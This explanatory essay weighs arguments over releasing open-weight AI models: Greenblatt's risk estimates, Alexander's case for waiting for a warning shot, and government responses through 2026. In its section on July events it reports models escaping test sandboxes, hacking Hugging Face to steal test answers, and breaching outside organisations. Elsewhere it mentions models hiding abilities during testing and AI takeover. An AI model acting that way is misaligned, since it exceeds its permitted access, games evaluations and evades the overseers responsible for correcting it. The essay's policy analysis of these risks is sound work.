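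The statement also leaves open what should happen to an open-weight model that fails mandatory testing. Testing would amount to a capability threshold if the government could block the model's release, but if it could only publish the results, the developer could release the model anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander describes most safety organisations as "quietly neutral" in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He found Amodei's position ambiguous for a similar reason, since the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

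### Greenblatt's case against campaigning

Some people who expect open-weight models to cause many deaths still think safety advocates should not campaign against them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued this in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), soon after Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4. He estimated that releasing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping those models closed and well protected.

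Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very bad pandemic. Greenblatt put the toll of Covid-19 at around 30 million and thought open release would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000. To get 100,000, the yearly chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or the average pandemic would have to kill about 100 million people. He may have been allowing for pandemics worse than Covid-19, since he stressed that a few extreme events account for much of the expected harm, but he did not show the calculation.

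His figure is about eight times the 12,000 deaths a year in Righetti's scenario, even though Righetti assumed a larger rise in the chance of an epidemic. Righetti's total is lower because each epidemic in his scenario would be less deadly. His numbers imply about 1.4 million deaths per additional epidemic, far fewer than Covid-19 caused.

Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubted that publishing the weights would bring that much more economic benefit than offering the same model as a service. On those grounds alone, he would consider releasing the weights harmful.

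Greenblatt still thought the benefits probably outweighed the harms, because open weights could reduce the risk of losing control of much more powerful AI later. Safety researchers outside the big companies can study a published model's internals and retrain it freely. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity.

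Twenty percent of the roughly 8 billion people alive is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open release would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. If it increased the toll by the same fraction, its total harm would double. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether open release makes a takeover slightly less or slightly more likely. Greenblatt thought it would make one less likely, but called the reduction "pretty uncertain" and noted that open weights might also help outsiders build more capable AI.

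He added that the benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models. In 2024, MIRI had asked the government to support something similar. If researchers had that access, both sides would have less reason to want dangerous models published.

Given this uncertainty, Greenblatt would not campaign for or against release. Open-weight models are popular, and he thought that by fighting their supporters, safety advocates would lose political support they needed for larger risks. He still wanted pressure on companies to keep their safety commitments and test their models properly. He also wanted developers of open-weight models to filter virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He thought much stricter order screening and customer checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA could remove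 most of the risk at this level of capability, and he wanted those too.

He expected release to become harmful once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He thought releasing models that greatly accelerated research into new biological weapons would probably be harmful too, though he was less sure. Even then, he was unsure about campaigning, because he guessed companies and governments would no longer want to publish such models. That guess seems less plausible now that Chinese developers have kept publishing the weights of models only months behind the frontier.

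### Objections to Greenblatt's argument

One commenter thought Greenblatt had overestimated the benefit to safety research. The commenter wrote that researchers had barely used the full DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. In the commenter's view, developers could preserve most of the research benefit for longer by publishing the smaller models and keeping the largest private. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time. Casper and colleagues cite two safety studies that DeepSeek's release of R1 made possible, which is some evidence for his view.

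Others questioned the estimate of deaths. One pointed out that terrorists already have many ways to do great damage cheaply and rarely use them. Greenblatt replied that his probabilities were low enough that a few moderately competent attempts would justify them. Another commenter thought 0.1% was too low.

Several objections concerned the larger risks that Greenblatt hoped open weights would reduce. A wave of biological attacks might make governments worse at handling AI just when good decisions mattered most. A country such as North Korea, which probably could not train a frontier model itself, might adapt a published one for weapons work. A model could also hide its abilities during testing, and its developer might then publish it without knowing it could spread by itself. Greenblatt's argument requires open weights to reduce the risk of losing control of AI on net, so even a small chance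 of these outcomes could reverse his conclusion.

Some people want to oppose open release while the harm is still modest, so that governments are used to restricting it by the time models are more dangerous. MIRI gave the NTIA a similar reason in 2024. Greenblatt was not persuaded, because he thought advocates would be starting a big fight for a doubtful gain, over a demand they only half believed in.

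One commenter suggested that at least some people should say in advance that publishing such models is a terrible idea, so that they are credible after something goes wrong. This is fairly close to Greenblatt's view. He was sympathetic to people who simply say a release is unacceptably dangerous, and by campaigning he meant things like lobbying, writing op-eds and organising employees.

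## Would a misuse disaster lead to useful restrictions?

Greenblatt thinks open release might do more good than harm, so he would not campaign against it. Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In August 2026 he argued on Astral Codex Ten that governments will probably restrict open-weight models after a first, fairly small disaster, whether or not safety advocates have spent years asking them to.

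### Alexander's argument for waiting

Alexander draws on the public reaction to the 11 September 2001 attacks and to Covid-19 to argue that people resist even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after one happens. Campaigning in advance is therefore slow and unpopular, and he would reserve it for dangers where waiting for a first small disaster would leave it too late to act.

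A takeover by superintelligent AI meets that test. Such a system would hide its intentions until it was confident of winning, and the research needed to stop it could take years. Alexander thinks open-weight models add little to this danger, because if the closed models are safe, people can prepare before open-weight models catch up.

Criminal hacking does not meet the test. Alexander expects it to cause billions of dollars in damage and lead to lawsuits against companies with poor security, and then to a ban on open-weight models, long before the internet stops working.

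Bioterrorism worries him more, but he notes that most bioterrorists have been incompetent. The median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list killed no one, and classic agents such as anthrax and ricin are hard to use at scale. He thinks AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, so an early AI-assisted anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one. He expects governments to then panic and ban everything.

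He also thinks a campaign now would fail, because supporters of open weights are powerful and sincere. Like Greenblatt, he would save advocates' political influence for other causes. He thinks advocates should state their predictions honestly and take no action. They could still support good policies that happen to hinder open release, as long as they admitted that effect. He sees benefits in open weights too, because people who own their AI do not need a company's permission to use it.

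The argument depends on someone finding out that AI was involved. A person running an open-weight model at home leaves no records with any company, so investigators would probably need the attacker's computer or a confession. Without either, two deaths from anthrax would look like any other anthrax deaths.

### How long the warning might last

Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold stage and the thousandfold stage. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If it doesn't, he expects hacking alone to get people's attention.

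An illustrative calculation shows how much this concession matters. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times is a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every three months, that would take 27 months. If people attempted attacks at random times, averaging one every two years, the expected number of attempts in that window would be 1.125, and the chance of none would be e^(−1.125), or about one in three.

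A law also takes time. Suppose it takes effect a year after the attack that prompts it. To arrive before the thousandfold stage, it would need an attack in the first 15 months, and the chance of no attempt in that time is 54%. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Illustrative assumptions | No recognised attack before 1,000 times | Law arrives too late, with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
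| Doubling every 3 months, one attempt every 2 years | 32% | 54% |
| The same, but one attempt a year | 11% | 29% |
| The same as the first row, but doubling every 6 months | 11% | 17% |
| The same as the first row, but investigators trace only half the attempts to AI | 57% | 73% |

Even a law that takes effect in time would leave earlier models in circulation. In the first row, an attack six months into the window would happen when AI made attacks 8 times as effective. By the time the law took effect a year later, people could have downloaded models that make attacks 128 times as effective, and they would keep those copies.

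These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how fast AI makes biological attacks more effective. Active Site's trial did not establish that AI helped novices at all. If progress is slow or stalls, waiting looks much safer.

Hacking is common enough that governments will have incidents to react to, but their response might not also reduce biological risk. Better security at banks, for example, would not reduce it. A ban on publishing models with strong hacking skills would probably cover most of the strongest general models, including those with the most knowledge of virology.

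### Whether people would read a disaster as a warning

People who worry about AI often call a harmful or alarming incident, short of the worst case, a "warning shot". One organiser who campaigns for a pause in AI development thinks it is a mistake to count on warning shots, because an incident works as a warning only for people who already understand what it means. The organiser imagines an AI system killing several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest.

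After a misuse attack, people would at least know that the harm was deliberate. But they could still blame the terrorist group, the company that supplied the DNA or the bank with poor security, and the law they wanted would depend on whom they blamed.

Another objection is that a warning shot, by definition, does limited damage, so people who doubted the danger can take it as reassurance. People disagree, for example, about whether the near misses of the Cold War prove that nuclear war almost happened or that it was never likely. People may also get used to minor AI incidents after several of them.

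Alexander has some support from political science, where researchers have found that governments can make large changes in a short period after a sudden shock. But the shock does not determine which changes they make, and advocates who have not prepared beforehand may have little influence on that choice.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, agrees with Alexander that smaller misuse disasters would probably come before a full loss of control. He doubts that governments will respond seriously until there is a catastrophe, or at least until people are badly hurt. By then dangerous models would already be public, and a government that could not control them might try to control people instead, through mass surveillance or authoritarian rule. He concludes that everyone would have been freer if the model had never been released. This is a serious objection even by Alexander's own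 standards, because he values open weights partly for the freedom they give people.

Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, is more confident that the American government will act, since it will not tolerate private individuals having such dangerous abilities. He worries that laws passed in a hurry tend to give the executive too much power, as the PATRIOT Act did after 11 September. He therefore wants Congress to pass a reasonable law, even an imperfect one, before the next crisis, and to give independent evaluators a formal role so that intelligence agencies do not make the decisions alone.

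Others want to prepare the response to a warning shot in advance, because officials choose badly when they are frightened. For open-weight models, that would mean agreeing on what level of ability is dangerous, how to test for it and a legal power to block a release. This could shorten the delay after an attack. In the first row of the illustrative example, cutting the delay from a year to three months would lower the chance that the law comes too late from 54% to 37%. Preparing would also require less political influence than campaigning for an immediate ban, though supporters of open release would probably still resist.

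### The responses to closed models in June and July 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence of how governments react. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls against two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Raffi Krikorian writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the White House had chosen a voluntary review system only ten days earlier. Anthropic said the only evidence it received was a verbal account of a narrow "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) that also worked on other public models. David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem.

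More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless because it took tools away from defenders while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who favours open models, adds that Moonshot and Z.ai released Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2 at about the same time, though he does not claim that these models equalled Mythos.

The order counts somewhat against Alexander's view that governments wait for a disaster, since officials acted because they feared what a model could do, not because they knew of an attack. They were concerned about security, and the order covered all foreign nationals, not only Chinese ones. According to Leicht, the administration later accepted Fable 5's release after Anthropic explained the filters that block dangerous requests. The developer of an open-weight model could not offer the same assurance.

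In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with their safeguards removed. According to the Center for AI Safety, the models broke out of their isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, without anyone telling them to. They were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations during testing. The Astral Codex Ten post treats the OpenAI incident as another example of the public reacting after the fact. The models were closed and acted on their own, so the incident concerned loss of control, not misuse.

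Members of Congress soon introduced two bipartisan bills. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill, so safety was a motive.

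Neither bill targeted open weights. Mowshowitz points out that the AI Kill Switch Act effectively exempts open-weight models, since it covers only models that large companies host. He also thought the political reaction was weak. When OpenAI's chief executive visited Congress shortly afterwards, the attack hardly came up.

### The review that reportedly leaves out open weights

President Trump signed an order in June that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its plan for these reviews. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the plan left out open models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that companies would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities,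 and that the government might review open-weight models later if their abilities jumped.

*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Mark MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, against possible restrictions on Chinese models. MacCarthy thinks the campaign succeeded so well that open-weight models escaped safety review too. If he is right, rivalry with China and commercial interests shaped the exemption more than any finding that open-weight models were safe.

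MacCarthy argues that the reasons for reviewing closed models apply equally to open ones. Security researchers reported that Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during testing, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the newer model from tests just because Meta intends to publish it. He would require every model to pass a review before entering the American market, which he thinks would also give the United States more leverage in safety talks with China.

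On 13 October, Adam Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework and that its coverage remained unclear, so the evidence for the exemption comes from press reports. If those reports are accurate, they support Alexander's judgement that the open-weights coalition is hard to beat, and suggest that it can keep winning after an alarming incident, at least when the incident involved closed models.

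### Attacks that used open-weight models

The closest test of Alexander's prediction came in South Korea, where a series of bank hacks became public on 30 September. The attacks affected 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

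The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program that lets an AI model search for security weaknesses and exploit them. The security company CrowdStrike suggested that the attacker mainly paired it with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and also used GLM-5.3 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, and DeepSeek is known for publishing its weights. But the attacker also used Grok 4.6, a closed model, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, so it is hard to know how much a ban on open-weight models would have prevented.

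South Korean officials responded by trying to improve the banks' defences. The head of the Financial Services Commission said there was no choice but to use AI against AI attacks, and considered relaxing rules that keep banks' internal networks separate from outside services. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed and planned to hold chief executives and boards more accountable. A parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the five largest commercial banks.

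Alexander predicted in August that criminals would use open-weight models for hacking and that people would blame companies for poor security. Both happened within two months, but South Korea did not respond with the ban he expected next. The damage was far below the billions of dollars he had in mind, so a larger attack might still lead to a ban.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It blamed the spread of hacking programs like ARTEX, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen no new kinds of weakness and thought ordinary good security would prevent nearly all the attacks. The advice is sensible, but it also gives officials a reason not to restrict open models.

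The FBI issued a wider warning on 5 December about campaigns that had run since at least October against governments, police and critical infrastructure. It did not identify the victims or announce any arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI called ARTEX one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks, and urged organisations to let software isolate infected systems and cancel stolen passwords without waiting for staff (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). In both the British and American cases, the motive was plainly security, and the response was advice to potential victims.

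ARTEX also shows how little a late takedown can achieve. Its developer released it in July, and people were misusing it by August. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. Some panels belonged to security researchers, and news coverage of the Korean attacks may have attracted new users. ARTEX is a program, not a model, but people can copy model weights the same way.

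### The November report on Chinese models

By 15 October the US government had still not added more Chinese developers to its trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response of limits on government purchases, technical barriers against copying and support for American competitors.

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report compares the models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American telephone networks bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs fear that businesses will become similarly dependent on Chinese AI. DoorDash told them it might need six months to replace one of the Chinese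 models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

The chairs also cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM, could build complete hacking tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. They call the South Korean attacks an early warning.

Their recommendations mostly address rivalry with China. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, punish companies that copy American models, and share more information about threats. Their main alternative to Chinese models is a national effort to build American ones that companies can download and adapt. That would make American businesses less dependent on China, but it would also give attackers another set of capable open-weight models.
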